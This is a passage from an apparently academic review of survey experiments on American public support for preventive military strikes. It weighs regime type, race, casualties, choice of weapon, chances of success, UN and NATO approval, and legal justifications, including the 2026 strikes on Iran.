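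The first survey randomly assigned the country's race, which allows a direct test of β. Respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a non-white country than a white one (p = 0.15, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time). Rathbun and colleagues had registered a prediction before the survey that there would be a difference, but they reported this result only in an online appendix. Democracy still lowered support by 0.25 points among people who had read the country's race, compared with 0.31 points among those who had not.

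The two sides also disagree about what the result for white countries means. The effect was −0.31 with or without the word "white", which Rathbun and colleagues count in their favour. Tomz and Weeks object that their opponents consider only the democracies. If people normally picture autocracies as non-white, learning that an autocracy is white should make them more reluctant to attack it. The gap between democracies and autocracies should then have shrunk, but it did not.

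### What remains in dispute

Tomz and Weeks's objection is right about the theory as Rathbun and colleagues first state it, but it does not rule out a narrower version. Some people might spare a country only if it is both democratic and white, and be equally willing to bomb all autocracies. In that case, describing the country as white would leave the effect of democracy unchanged and describing it as non-white would reduce it, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Tomz and Weeks would call race a moderator here, meaning that it changes the size of democracy's effect but is not the reason the effect exists.

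The surveys are too small to settle whether this happens. In the second one, the reduction for non-white countries was 0.25 points, but plausible values range from slightly below zero to 0.52, nearly the whole effect. Averaging the reductions in the two surveys, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 0.21 with a margin of error of about 0.22, which is only suggestive. The same imprecision weakens some of the null results in the reply. For example, the comparison of 0.31 with 0.25 has a margin of error of about 0.35 points, so it could have missed a large racial effect.

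The results on ethnocentrism are also unstable. The more and less ethnocentric halves of the sample differed in how they responded to a non-white country, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first of the two surveys. It disappeared there too when Tomz and Weeks measured ethnocentrism with two questions about ethnic groups that Rathbun and colleagues had asked but not used. The questions Rathbun and colleagues did use were about "my culture", and Americans who are proud of their culture may be proud partly of its democracy, and so favour other democracies for reasons that have little to do with race.

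The evidence that democracy matters when race is held fixed is much clearer. In the second survey, respondents who knew that the country was mostly non-white were still 0.31 points less willing to strike if it was a democracy, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey also tried vignettes they had designed to stop people from inferring other traits from the word "democracy", and the effect became slightly larger. Unconscious associations remain possible, since people may not write down assumptions they do not know they are making. Tomz and Weeks suggest that future studies use tests designed to detect them.

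### The same experiment in seven countries

Most of this evidence is American. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated the experiment, along with three others from international relations, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They chose democracies that differed in region, military spending and length of democratic history, and in early 2023 surveyed about 3,000 people in each. The test was not fully independent, because Weeks was one of the four researchers, but the team registered its predictions and methods in advance.

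Across the seven countries, people were less willing to strike a democracy, but the average effect was about half the size of the original. If that proportion holds in percentage points, the American figure of 11 would fall to five or six. The effect was clear in five countries and weaker in Nigeria, where it just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing seven countries. The survey found no effect in India. The estimate there was −0.01 with a margin of error of 0.09, so the survey was large enough to rule out all but a small effect.

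Bassan-Nygate and colleagues checked several explanations for the Indian result, including inattentive respondents and an implausible scenario, and found no support for them. Indian respondents did express the weakest commitment to democratic norms of the seven samples, and within India the effect of democracy seemed to be larger among people with a stronger commitment (p = 0.058). The researchers also speculate that Indians may have learned from Pakistan, which has been a democracy for significant parts of its history, that a democracy can be a threat. If so, democracy reduces support for a strike because people expect democracies to behave peacefully, and it will not have this effect on people whose experience contradicts that expectation.

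All seven countries were democracies, and the study was too small to compare the size of the effect between them. It therefore provides little evidence about how citizens of autocracies would respond, or whether Germans are more reluctant than Americans to bomb a fellow democracy.

### Allies, trading partners and strong powers

In early 2026, 49% of Americans supported airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. If Iran had been a democracy but otherwise identical, support would have been about 38% by the original American estimate, or 43% to 44% by the smaller average from the seven-country study. A drop of either size would matter to a government whose public is evenly divided, but it would not rule out a strike, and partisan loyalty or a convincing claim of imminent danger could outweigh it.

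An alliance with the target would probably reduce support for a strike further, because it affects the same two beliefs that made people reluctant to attack democracies. A nuclear-armed ally seems less threatening than a nuclear-armed enemy, and attacking an ally breaks a promise. Trade gives people a material reason to oppose a strike, since attacking a trading partner is expensive. Concern about costs explained little of the reluctance to attack democracies, so trade may matter less than an alliance, although people may also take heavy trade as a sign of friendly intentions.

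A target's military strength could raise or lower support for a strike. A strong country can retaliate, which makes a strike more dangerous, but people may also be more anxious to keep such a country from getting nuclear weapons. The experiment gives only limited guidance on this question because its vignette compared conventional forces and did not describe missiles landing on American bases or cities. Respondents who read about such retaliation might give the expected losses much more weight.

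These features usually occur together in real countries. The gap in support between striking an isolated autocracy and striking a democratic ally that trades heavily with the United States should therefore be larger than the 11 points for democracy alone. It is probably smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because some people who would refuse to bomb a democracy would already refuse to bomb an ally.

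Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the countries that American pollsters have asked about most, are all autocracies outside the American alliance system, and the United States trades little with any of them. Support for striking them, as in Silverstone's question about Iran, is therefore likely to be near the upper end of support for preventive strikes. These figures are a poor guide to support for striking a country such as China, which is also an autocracy but is a major trading partner and can hit back.

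## Casualties, chances of success and the choice of weapon

Before ordering a preventive strike, a government has to estimate whether it will work, how many of its own people may die and how many foreigners it will kill. The experiments on regime type did not vary these estimates directly. Other researchers have, mostly to settle a dispute about how people judge the use of force. One side holds that people weigh harm against results, and will back whatever achieves the goal with the least harm to their own country. The other holds that people also follow fixed rules, such as never using nuclear weapons first or never killing civilians on purpose, even when breaking them would bring a better result.

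To test this, researchers can describe two attacks with the same odds of success and the same death toll but different weapons. Someone who judges only by results should have no preference, while someone who opposes one of the weapons on principle should refuse it however well it works. Many people instead dislike the weapon but accept it if its advantage is large enough, so the experiments mostly measure how large that advantage has to be.

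People who judge a strike by its results can also disagree about which results count. Someone who counts only American lives and someone who counts every life equally would disagree about bombing a city to save American soldiers. A finding that casualties reduce support is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose casualties they are.

The scenarios also differ. Two of the main experiments describe something close to a preventive strike, the others are set in a war that has already begun, and none describes a preemptive strike.

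### Chances of success

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional attack on a laboratory in Syria where al Qaeda was making nuclear weapons. The purpose was preventive, although the United States was already fighting al Qaeda. The nuclear attack always had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory. When the conventional attack had the same chance, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to 39% when the conventional attack's chance of success was 70%, and to 51% when it was 45%.

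Press and his co-authors concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. But about half of the respondents still avoided the nuclear attack when the alternative was only half as likely to work, which suggests a stronger aversion. They may still have been weighing consequences. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, note that opposition in the 2013 study came mainly from fear of setting a precedent that would lead to nuclear strikes on the United States.

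*What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (Haworth, Sagan and Valentino, 2019, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) uses the scenario closest to a preventive strike on a state. In February 2019, YouGov showed 3,000 Americans one of five versions of a fictional news story in which North Korea resumed testing a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the continental United States, and officials in Washington were considering a large "preventive" airstrike on its nuclear forces. The strike would have targeted an existing arsenal, but the story did not describe a North Korean attack as imminent.

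| Weapon | Where North Korea might retaliate | Chance of success | North Koreans killed | Preferred to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | South Korea only | 90% | 15,000 | Below 41%, but not significantly |
| Conventional | South Korea and three US cities | 90% | 15,000 | 41% |
| Conventional | South Korea and three US cities | 50% | 15,000 | 23% |
| Nuclear | Cities, according to the article | 90% | 15,000 | 33% |
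| Nuclear | Cities, according to the article | 90% | 1.1 million | No significant change from 33% |

None of these versions produced a majority for striking. A sixth group read that North Korea had also attacked a US Navy ship and killed 46 sailors, and 52% of that group preferred a massive conventional attack. That attack would be retaliation, so the result is weak evidence about support for prevention, but it shows how much support can depend on whether the enemy attacked first.

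The chance of success had the clearest effect. Reducing it from 90% to 50% lowered support by 18 points, far more than random variation would produce if each group had about 500 people.

However, the drop combines two considerations, the strike's odds of success and the American deaths expected if it failed. After a failed strike, North Korea could retaliate and kill up to 13,500 Americans in Korea and 300,000 at home. If the chance of retaliation rises from 10% to 50%, the expected number of American deaths (the number multiplied by its probability) rises from at most about 31,000 to at most about 157,000. A respondent who cared only about American lives would have turned against the strike, and so would one who disliked a plan with even odds of failing.

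The first two versions suggest that the number of deaths was not the main reason. Putting American cities at risk raised expected American deaths from about 1,350 to 31,000, yet support did not fall. Haworth and colleagues suspect that respondents took the danger to American cities as a sign that North Korea would probably attack, which made it more urgent to destroy its weapons. They also suggest that people treat a 90% chance as practically certain. If so, respondents may have given little weight to retaliation until the odds fell to 50%.

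Experts on North Korea would not put the chance of success at 90%. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, has said that no conceivable airstrike could destroy all of the country's nuclear weapons, because nobody knows where they all are. But a third of respondents who read a version of the story without odds put the chance of destroying every weapon with a conventional strike at 75% or more. People who thought complete success very likely were three times as likely to prefer the strike. Some of them may have been optimistic because they already wanted to attack, but the experiment with stated odds shows that the odds also affect support. Support among an informed public might therefore be closer to the 23% than to the 41%. Opinion would still be divided, since with even odds of success, 44% of President Trump's supporters preferred the strike, compared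 with 8% of everyone else.

*A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019), published by the specialist North Korea website 38 North, objects that the story left out diplomacy and deterrence and told respondents that a later strike would work less well. Both choices probably raised support. In the same survey, 63% said that the threat of devastating retaliation could deter Kim Jong Un from using nuclear weapons, so mentioning deterrence might have changed some answers. The news agency UPI (2019) called the strike "preemptive" in its report, which would have led readers to imagine an attack that the story never mentioned.

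Haworth and colleagues also asked whether respondents would approve if the president ordered the strike, regardless of their own preference. In every version, more respondents approved of the strike than preferred it. For example, 33% preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 people, and 50% approved of it. A president deciding whether to strike would care more about approval, although this figure describes the first reaction, before anyone knows the strike's results.

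### American lives

Unlike the Korean scenario, in which a US strike leads to American deaths, the best-known experiment on civilian deaths describes a strike that would save American lives. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) wanted to recreate President Truman's choice in 1945 between bombing Japanese cities and invading Japan. According to Stanford News (2017), respondents in the July 2015 survey read that Iran had attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and that Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, in which case 20,000 Americans would die, or bomb Iranian civilians to end the war sooner. Since Iran had started the war and the fighting was under way, the bombing would be neither preventive nor preemptive.

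Sagan and Valentino kept the number of American deaths fixed, but a later experiment in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) varied it. In autumn 2024, 2,957 Americans read a similar story in which continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 US troops, depending on the version, and a nuclear strike would prevent all of those deaths. People who opposed nuclear weapons were more willing to accept their use when more troops were at risk. Support for the nuclear option was significant even with only 100 troops at risk. Support was lower in a version that described political tension at home and gave no figure for troop deaths.

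These respondents' support for a strike depended on more than the number of soldiers it would save. In one version, the strike reduced expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero, and in another from 20,000 to 12,000. Both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers, but the first attracted more support. The researchers had predicted this from prospect theory, a model of choice under risk in which each additional death matters less to people as the total grows, so the same reduction matters more when fewer deaths are expected.

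Support for a strike rises with the number of American deaths it would prevent and should fall with the number it would cause, although in the Korean survey people seemed to respond more to the probability of failure than to the size of the loss. A preventive strike usually resembles the Korean case, because it exposes Americans to retaliation now to make them safer in a later war that might never happen. A government can try to present it as the Iranian case by arguing that American soldiers will otherwise have to fight a nuclear-armed enemy. People who accept that argument may respond as they did to the Iranian scenario. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that Sagan himself warned against applying the Iran results directly to North Korea.

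Ordinary polls also suggest that people dislike risking their own troops. Haworth and colleagues cite a 2017 Chicago Council survey in which 40% supported airstrikes on North Korea's nuclear production facilities and 28% supported sending troops to destroy them. In the Council's 2026 survey on Iran, the gap was ten points. But the questions did not mention casualties, and respondents may also have opposed sending troops because it suggests a longer war and perhaps an occupation.

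### Foreign civilians

Sagan and Valentino's best-known result is that support for the nuclear strike changed little with the number of Iranians killed. In one version the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, or five for every American soldier saved, and in another it would kill 2 million, or 100 for every soldier. The Harvard Crimson (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that about 60% approved in both cases. The share who preferred the strike fell a little more as the death toll rose. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) reports 55.6% for the smaller toll, and Washington Monthly reports almost half for the larger one.

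The survey was too small to show whether that drop was real. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* gives the sample as 620, and the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery give it as 750. Respondents were split among at least three versions of the story, so each version had at most 250 readers on average, and the margin of error on a difference between versions is at least 8 or 9 points. The data do rule out a collapse in support when civilian deaths rise twentyfold.

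The Korean survey also found no significant change in overall preference for the nuclear strike when the number of deaths rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million, a million of them civilians. But among people who opposed the death penalty, preference for the strike fell from 26% to 7%. Among people who favoured it, preference rose from 38% to 49%, though this rise could be due to chance. One supporter of both the strike and the death penalty explained that the strike was the best chance of "eliminating the North Koreans". A stable average can therefore hide many people who care a great deal about foreign deaths, if others do not care or even regard the deaths as a benefit.

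*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* links support for nuclear strikes to a general wish to punish, which the researchers measured with eight questions. Some were closely related to punishment, such as whether some people deserve to suffer, but others asked about abortion, gun control, border closure and Confederate monuments. On this index, 67.6% of Republicans and 7.7% of Democrats were highly punitive, so it is hard to separate punitiveness from party. A question about the death penalty alone would probably be a better measure, although it also divides the parties.

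Another version of the Iran experiment suggests that saving soldiers was not the only motive. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, notes that over 40% of respondents would kill 100,000 Iranians rather than accept a settlement that left Ayatollah Khamenei in place as a spiritual leader, even though the settlement would have ended the war without more American deaths. These respondents may have doubted that the settlement would last, or they may have wanted total victory or revenge.

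Carpenter and Montgomery doubted that Americans care so little about civilian immunity, the rule against deliberately attacking civilians. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they repeated the Iran survey and found more respect for the rule when they asked about it directly. The disagreement is partly about which question reveals what people think. A direct question reminds respondents of the rule, while the original story reminded them of 20,000 soldiers and offered them only two ways to fight. Carpenter, Montgomery and a third researcher later argued that such experiments can prime Americans to endorse war crimes.

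Both answers may be sincere. Civilian immunity may work like the imminence rule in Silverstone's survey, which most people believe in but some will set aside when a story gives them a strong enough reason. In public debate, opponents of a strike would mention civilian immunity and supporters would mention the soldiers, so actual support might fall between the two sets of results.

Respondents may also lack a clear picture of what they are approving. Political Violence at Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* (2019) describes another YouGov study, in which people chose between nuclear and conventional bombs to strike an enemy. Learning about the real effects of nuclear weapons could change their attitudes to using them against foreign civilians. Many people apparently find a death toll of 2 million less vivid than a description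 of what a nuclear explosion does to its victims.

### Deaths, odds and weapons on one scale

Allison and colleagues, writing in the Journal of Peace Research, used a conjoint experiment to compare all these considerations. In January 2023, they surveyed 1,046 American adults about a hypothetical war in which Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. The United States was considering an attack on a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships. The strike would therefore support an ally in a war already under way, against an enemy with nuclear weapons.

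Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes, which varied in the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%), and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Respondents rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and chose one from each pair. The table shows how the ratings differed from a baseline of a conventional strike with a 65% chance of success that would kill some people.

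| Change from the baseline strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapons | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success | +0.18 |
| Many people killed | −0.33 |
| A massive number killed | −0.57 |

The baseline strike itself scored 2.84, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Whether the target was Chinese or Russian made almost no difference.

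In the experiment by Allison and colleagues, casualties influenced support more than the choice between cyber, conventional and cluster weapons did. But switching from conventional to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons lowered approval by more than going from some deaths to a massive number. The researchers conclude that casualties had the strongest influence, and more respondents called the number of casualties very important to their decision (71.4%) than said the same of the weapon (57.6%). The random assignment gives better evidence than these answers, however, because people are not always good judges of their own reasons.

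The article describes the deaths as civilian casualties, but the strike descriptions mentioned only "people". Some respondents may have pictured factory workers or soldiers, so the deaths of clearly innocent civilians could have a larger effect. All the deaths were on the enemy's side, and the experiment did not vary American losses.

The small effect of success also calls for caution, because the researchers compared a 65% chance with a 95% chance, a narrower range than the 50% and 90% that Haworth and colleagues compared. A wider range would probably have produced a larger effect. Still, respondents were clearly willing to give up some effectiveness to save foreign lives. They were 23.1 percentage points more likely to choose a strike with few deaths and a 65% chance of success than one with massive deaths and a 95% chance.

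This appears to contradict the Iran and Korea surveys, where many more foreign deaths hardly changed support. The choice of weapon may explain part of the difference. Raising the death toll from some deaths to a massive number lowered approval by 0.72 points for conventional strikes, but by only 0.30 for nuclear strikes. Allison and colleagues suggest that people already assume a nuclear weapon will kill a great many, so telling them this has little further effect. Both earlier surveys raised the death toll only for nuclear strikes, so they may have understated how much foreign deaths matter in conventional strikes. The stakes also differed, because the attack on the factory did not save any specified number of American soldiers.

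### Rules about weapons

The type of weapon mattered a great deal even after the experiment fixed the chances of success and the number of deaths, so respondents were not judging strikes only by their results. When they had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65% chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. In the 2013 study, where the conventional weapon was only 20 percentage points less likely to work, about 61% preferred it.

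Some of this difference may be due to the opponents, since China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons and Al Qaeda could not. Allison and colleagues checked whether fear of retaliation explained the order of the weapons, and found that respondents expected a significant Chinese counterattack about as often after a conventional strike (87.1%) as after a chemical one (87.6%). But they did not ask how severe the counterattack would be. Someone who expects retaliation in kind has a practical reason to avoid nuclear weapons, even if they think retaliation is equally likely after a conventional strike.

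As with the word "democracy", people may assume more than the description says. They may not believe that a nuclear attack would kill only "some" people, and they may also think of radiation and of later wars in which other countries use nuclear weapons. Their dislike of nuclear weapons may seem to be a fixed rule but could come partly from these expectations. Allison and colleagues describe the type of weapon as a mental shortcut that brings to mind moral judgements and assumptions about the consequences together. This account seems to fit the data better than either side of the original dispute. Legal rules may influence people in the same indirect way, since Janina Dill and Livia Schubiger found that wartime preferences often match legal principles when nobody has mentioned the law.

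In the other two surveys, the weapon mattered less. Sagan and Valentino included a conventional attack that would also kill 100,000 Iranians, and The National Interest reports that 67% preferred it to the ground war, 11 points more than preferred the nuclear attack. For a sample of that size, the gap is only slightly larger than chance could produce. Haworth and colleagues found no significant drop in support when the strike on North Korea was nuclear. Both surveys gave each respondent one kind of strike to accept or refuse. Because they couldn't choose a different weapon, respondents offered a nuclear strike could avoid it only by giving up the attack.

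A terrible option can also look moderate when it is listed beside a worse one. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* describes how respondents first chose between the ground war and one nuclear strike, and later saw two nuclear strikes side by side, one expected to kill 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. Some who had been appalled by the smaller strike came to support it as the lesser evil. Officials might similarly increase public support for a limited strike by presenting it next to a much bloodier plan.

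Most preventive strikes use conventional weapons or sabotage, so the comparison between cyber and conventional attacks is the most relevant one for governments. Respondents chose cyber attacks more often than any other kind, but their advantage over conventional weapons on the approval scale was small enough that it could be due to chance. The advantage was larger, at 0.17 points, when the attack would kill some people, and almost disappeared when it would kill many. This pattern is also uncertain, but it suggests that people like cyber attacks because they expect them to kill almost no one. Every cyber attack in the experiment killed someone, which real ones very rarely do, so the experiment may understate support for a cyber attack that only damages machines.

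## Legal authority: the United Nations, Congress and claims of self-defence

A government that wants to strike a rival's weapons programme can ask for legal authority or claim to have it already. Internationally, it can ask the UN Security Council, where five of the fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a decision. In the United States, most people think the president should also ask Congress. Approval from either body raises support for using force, but researchers disagree about why. Some people who say approval is necessary still support force without it.

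### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists two exceptions: force authorised by the Security Council (Article 42), and necessary and proportionate self-defence in response to an armed attack on the state itself or on another state it helps to defend (Article 51). A preventive strike is not a response to an armed attack, so most lawyers consider it unlawful unless the Security Council authorises it.

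They disagree more about how close an attack must be before a state can respond. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) observes that few provisions are as settled in principle and as contested in application as Article 51. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes three readings, according to Middle East Eye. Under the strictest, a state may use force only after an attack. A looser reading also allows force against an imminent attack. "Imminent" can mean either that the attack is about to happen, or that the enemy intends and is able to attack and this is the last chance to stop it. The loosest reading would allow preventive strikes, and Milanovic considers it incompatible with the Charter.

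The "last chance" version of imminence comes quite close to prevention, as the Osirak case suggests. But a government that relies on it must also show that the enemy intends to attack, and an unfinished bomb is weak evidence of that.

Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 had neither Security Council authorisation nor an actual or imminent attack to justify them, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that the attack of February 2026 was also unlawful. Its two authors had been more sympathetic to Israel in 2025, when they saw the strikes as part of a war that Iran was already waging through armed groups in the region. They found the 2026 attack harder to defend, partly because there had since been ceasefires and partly because the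 earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, which weakened the legal case for another preventive strike.

### How much UN approval adds to support

In its 2004 survey, the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations asked Americans about five purposes for using force. For each, it asked whether the UN Security Council should have the right to authorise force, and whether a country should have the right to use force without UN approval.

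| Purpose of the force | Security Council should have the right to authorise it | A country should have the right without UN approval | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent severe human rights violations such as genocide | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| Stop a country from supporting terrorist groups | 81% | 61% | 20 |
| Defend a country that has been attacked | 77% | 59% | 18 |
| Prevent a country from acquiring nuclear weapons | 70% | 50% | 20 |
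| Restore an overthrown democratic government | 60% | 40% | 20 |

UN approval raised support by nearly the same amount for every purpose, although the law treats those purposes differently. Article 51 lets a country help defend another that has been attacked, without a Security Council vote, but it does not let a country bomb a nuclear programme. If respondents had been applying the law, UN approval should have mattered much less for defending a victim of attack than for stopping a nuclear programme, yet it added 18 points to support for the first and 20 points to support for the second. Respondents may still have cared about legality without knowing what the law says.

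On nuclear weapons, foreign policy leaders, who presumably knew more about the law, distinguished more sharply between the Security Council and a country acting alone. Of them, 62% would give the Council the right to authorise force, and 34% would give a country the right to use force on its own.

Besides these questions about rights in general, the survey asked whether Americans would support using US force to destroy North Korea's nuclear capability if the country continued to develop it. Half of the question's versions said that the Security Council approved, and the other half said that it did not. Support averaged 66% with approval and 48% without it, a difference of 18 points. Because every version stated whether the Council approved, the results don't show how people would respond if a president never raised the matter at the UN.

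In the same survey, 68% said that the United States would need Security Council approval before attacking North Korea, and 25% said it would not. Even if the other 32% had all supported a strike without approval, they would account for only 32 of the 48 points of support. So at least 16% of the public, or nearly a quarter of those who said approval was necessary, would probably have supported a strike without it.

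People can also come to believe that the UN has approved a war when it has not. In 2002, 65% of Americans said that the United States should invade Iraq only with UN approval and the support of its allies. *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions* (Mikulaschek, 2017) cites a poll showing that by 21 February 2003, 68% thought Security Council resolution 1441, which the Council had passed unanimously the previous year, authorised the war. Most legal experts would say that it did not.

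More recent figures are lower but not really comparable. In the 2026 survey by Smeltz and colleagues, 38% considered Security Council approval necessary before using force against Iran's nuclear facilities, and another 37% called it preferable but not necessary. The 2004 question about North Korea did not offer that second answer, which some of the 68% would probably have chosen.

### Why approval raises support

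People might value UN approval of a war because it makes the war lawful, suggests that the war is wise, or means that other countries will share the cost. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) used survey data and an experiment about a hypothetical American use of force to show that the positions of international institutions affect public support. The idea behind the title is that voters cannot easily judge a president's case for war themselves, and a president who wants a war has reason to exaggerate it. The Security Council includes governments that are usually more reluctant to see the United States use force, so their agreement is useful evidence that the case is sound.

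Mikulaschek tested these explanations against each other in an online survey of 3,824 Americans. Respondents read about one country invading another and, separately, about a genocide. All but a control group also read how the Security Council had responded to a proposed American intervention. The table gives the share who favoured intervening and the share who would blame the US government if the war against the invader turned out longer and more expensive than expected.

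| Security Council's position | Favour intervening against the invader | Favour stopping the genocide | Would blame the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised unanimously | 75% | 85% | 20% |
| Authorised, but three small nearby countries voted against | 65% | 79% | 26% |
| Not authorised because of a Russian veto | 62% | 76% | 34% |
| Not authorised because most countries were opposed | 54% | 74% | 44% |

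The effect of the three dissenting votes is hard to explain by law. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so the intervention was equally lawful with or without the dissent, but support was six to ten points lower with it. The Russian veto left the intervention without authorisation, yet support was only about three points lower than when the Council authorised it over the small countries' objections. In either scenario, a difference that small could be due to chance.

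Respondents seem to have cared more about which countries objected, and how many, than about whether the vote passed. The right of self-defence does not seem to explain this. Driving out an invader can be lawful self-defence despite a veto, but the difference was the same for the genocide, where that argument does not apply. The dissenters were also neighbours of the country in trouble, and some respondents may have thought those countries had good local reasons to object.

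Mikulaschek then used mediation analysis, as Tomz and Weeks did in studying democracy, to estimate which beliefs linked a unanimous vote to higher support. The three that did were that other countries would share the burden, that the United States would gain more than it lost, and that the intervention had a stronger legal basis. The belief about law was mistaken, but it suggests that some respondents wanted the war to be lawful. Views about morality and the chances of success made no clear difference.

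Another part of the experiment casts some doubt on the role of burden-sharing. Half of the respondents read that a large coalition would carry out the intervention, and they were no more likely to support it than those who read that the United States would act alone. If people valued a unanimous vote mainly because they expected other countries to help, reading about a coalition should have raised support too. Reading about a coalition did make respondents less likely to blame the government if the war went badly.

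*Social Cues* (Chu 2025) also provides evidence against a purely legal explanation. It compares the Security Council with NATO, the military alliance of North American and European countries, which has no power to make a war lawful. In a survey of 1,000 Americans about using force to protect civilians, support was 26.4 points higher when NATO alone endorsed the intervention than when both bodies opposed it. Adding the Security Council's endorsement raised support by another 4.3 points, which could be due to chance. In a second, smaller survey that varied the two endorsements separately, NATO's endorsement added 15.7 points on average and the Security Council's added 6.

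Polls on real wars are consistent with this. Support was 57% for the intervention in Bosnia, which the Security Council and NATO both approved, and 53% for the one in Kosovo, which NATO carried out without the Security Council's approval. Chu argues that people take their cue from countries they identify with, in this case other democracies. NATO's endorsement raised support by 22.6 points among Americans who saw its leading members as friendly and by 6.9 points among those who saw them as less friendly, but the sample was too small to be confident that the effect differed between the two groups (p = 0.086).

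Chu also tried to rule out cost as the reason NATO's endorsement had an effect. Some respondents read how much the operation would cost the United States and that the country would send no ground troops, and the endorsement had the same effect on them as on everyone else. However, one of the "social" reasons Chu identifies is the belief that other countries will join in, which accounts for an estimated 3.9 of the 26.4 points. People with that belief may not want the United States to act alone, as Chu supposes, or they may just want other countries to help with the operation.

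Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that approval matters mainly as evidence of what other governments think, and that its formal legal effect adds little. But none of the scenarios was preventive, and all involved an invasion or a massacre, which gives people a strong reason to intervene regardless of the law. Legality might matter more when no attack or atrocity is under way. Other governments' judgment might also matter more, because the case for a preventive strike usually depends on secret intelligence about a rival's plans. The North Korea questions come closest to measuring how approval affects support for a preventive strike, but they cannot distinguish between the legal effect of approval and its value as evidence of what other governments think.

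### Legal and moral rules that nobody mentions

Other experiments have found that Americans are more willing to support a use of force when told it is legal. It is unclear whether they like the rule itself or just the assurance that the action is legal. In their 2021 article *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger gave 3,000 Americans scenarios that did not mention law. The scenarios varied the cause of a war and the details of particular attacks and strategies. Dill and Schubiger compared the answers with what three kinds of reasoning would predict.

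Someone reasoning militarily would choose whatever did most to help win the war and keep American soldiers alive. Someone reasoning legally would never target civilians, would minimize accidental civilian deaths, and would apply these rules whichever side was in the right. For moral reasoning, Dill and Schubiger used reductive individualism, a theory which holds that civilians who contribute to an unjust war lose some of their protection.

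The answers were closest to the legal pattern. Respondents preferred military targets to civilian ones, favoured attacks that would kill fewer foreign civilians, and did not consistently distinguish civilians who contributed to the enemy's war from those who did not. Winning mattered to them but was not their overriding concern. Only the wish to keep American casualties low outweighed the legal rules when the two conflicted.

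Almost all of these results concern how to fight once a war has started. The main finding about going to war is that respondents were more supportive of force when the United States had a just cause. The results do not show that Americans also instinctively follow the law against preventive strikes, because sparing civilians and waiting to be attacked are separate rules. In the 2004 survey, half the public would have let a country attack first to stop a nuclear programme.

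The more recent experiment by Dill and colleagues, on the consent of the local population, does concern going to war. They asked 3,360 Americans about intervening in Esor, a fictional country, to rescue a minority that the government was threatening with ethnic cleansing. Each respondent judged ten versions of the intervention, which varied in whether the minority wanted it, how likely it was to succeed, and how much harm it would do to the minority and to bystanders.

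When respondents had to choose between interventions, consent mattered about as much as the chance of success, though less than the expected harm. Consent raised support even when respondents read that the intervention would be costless, and it did not become more important as the risks grew. This suggests that people don't value consent only because a welcome intervention is likely to go better. Dill and colleagues conclude that Americans value consent on principle, because it is paternalistic to fight for people who do not want it. The effect of consent was similar across party, race and gender, unlike most attitudes to striking first that pollsters have measured.

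This principle applies to wars meant to help another population. A government that bombs a reactor for its own safety has no reason to ask whether the people living nearby want its help. But governments often justify a war both as self-protection and as help for others. Vice President Dick Cheney justified invading Iraq chiefly by the danger of its weapons, but he also predicted before the invasion that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. Such a claim may win support that the security argument alone would not, and may lose it if the population turns out to be hostile.

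### Claiming self-defence

Without a Security Council vote authorising its 2026 attack on Iran, the United States had to justify the attack as self-defence, and its officials did so in several ways. According to Just Security's account of the international reaction, the ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, presented 47 years of Iranian hostility and terrorism as a series of armed attacks. President Trump claimed that the Iranians "were going to attack first". The White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) describes a letter to the Security Council on 10 March in which the United States claimed both self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel.

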